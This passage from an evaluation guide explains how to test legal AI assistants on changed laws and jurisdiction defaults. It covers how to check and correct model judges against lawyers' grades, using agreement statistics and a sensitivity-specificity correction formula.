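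*NitiBench+* stores two versions of each cited section for its 1,670 questions: the text in force when the court decided the case, and the current text. When 13 models received the current text instead of the earlier text, their scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 on questions where the rule had changed, but didn't fall where only the wording had changed. Checking the section numbers didn't reveal the problem, because a model can cite the right section and apply the wrong version.

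A developer can store each expected answer with its source and the dates it applies, and can schedule some retests in advance. For example, the new US federal test for who counts as an employee takes effect on January 22, 2027, so the developer could ask the assistant about work done on January 15 and on January 29 of that year and expect answers based on different rules.

Court rulings need different treatment, because a court usually declares what a statute already meant. The UK Supreme Court's 2025 reading of "sex" in the Equality Act therefore generally also applies to disputes about events in 2023. But someone asking what the regulator advised in 2023 still needs the advice given then. The retest should also include related questions that the ruling did not affect, such as whether a gender recognition certificate changes a birth certificate, in case the model has learned to apply the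 new definition everywhere.

One retest soon after the law changes isn't enough. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 answered every question on offer and acceptance correctly, but only seven out of ten on a 2018 amendment and related recent cases. Perplexity got six of those right and Meta AI five. Ten questions are too few to rank the chatbots, since the Wilson interval for seven out of ten runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. But the drop suggests that models can still have trouble with a change eight years later.

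The judge's reference material has to change at the same time. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether judges noticed answers that cited replaced internet standards. When the judges had only the old and new texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 such answers. When the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old documents as in force, Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught nine. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches but also led to more false alarms. A judge with an outdated table of legal definitions may therefore do worse than one with no table.

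### Checking the judge against lawyers

Lawyers can't read every reply, so a developer will probably need a model to judge most of them. To check the judge, the developer can sample replies from every condition, language and jurisdiction, and have two lawyers from each jurisdiction grade them separately without seeing the judge's verdicts. The lawyers' agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for the lawyers' grades. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

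Researchers usually report agreement between model judges and human experts as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Akyürek and colleagues found values of 0.54 to 0.61 between three model judges and experts, compared with 0.59 between the experts themselves. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a model judge and four legal experts reached only 0.45 on the category of result in 50 appeal cases. Prior and colleagues found that agreement depends on what the model judge has to assess, with theirs scoring 0.86 against a legal expert on whether the outcome was right but 0.55 on whether the answer cited the correct provisions.

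This suggests that in the four-condition test, the lawyers should spend most of their time on definitions and scope. Local raters without legal training can do much of the work of checking whether a reply asks a question, since that is visible in the text.

#### Correcting the judge's score

The developer can use the lawyers' grades to correct the judge's total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula. Applied to silent defaults, sensitivity is the share of real ones that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes:

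Corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12 of 100 replies, and the lawyers' grades show a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9 per cent. If the specificity were 0.90, the corrected rate would be only about 3 per cent, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

The correction also adds uncertainty. If the lawyers had graded 100 real silent defaults and 100 acceptable replies to measure the judge's accuracy, the 95 per cent interval from Lee and colleagues' method would run from 0 to about 21 per cent. Therefore, the earlier range of 7 to 20 per cent is justified only if lawyers checked all 100 replies or the judge makes no mistakes. In this example, grading more acceptable replies would narrow the interval faster than grading more silent defaults. *Bias and Uncertainty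 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a developer shouldn't assume a judge is equally accurate on every model it grades.

#### When the judge shares the model's defaults

A judge model trained on much the same text as the tested model may also default to American law, and so accept an answer that gives the American definition without saying so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in general knowledge tests, judge models marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

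Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If all ten assume American law, even a unanimous vote doesn't show that an answer is right for another country.

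A model judge that works well for one group of users may also fail for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-made stories. The correlation between model judges' ratings and those of local raters was 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories, but 0.26 to 0.40 for AmaXhosa ones. These ratings concerned culture, not law. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists legal judging across languages as a subject for future work.

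To make the judge rely less on assumptions, the developer can give it the user's hidden location and the lawyer's expected answer, then ask narrow questions such as "Which country's rule does this reply apply?" and "Does the reply name that country?"

Planted errors can show whether an automated judge catches answers that assume a jurisdiction without naming it. The developer takes 50 correct answers about Spanish law and 50 about American law, and deletes the name of the place from each. This leaves answers such as "App couriers are employees and get 30 days' holiday" and "App couriers are independent contractors and get no paid holiday". The judge should flag both if the user hasn't given a location. If it flags 45 of the Spanish answers but only 25 of the American ones, it is treating American law as the default, and the developer should have people grade replies for this error until a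 better judge passes the same check.
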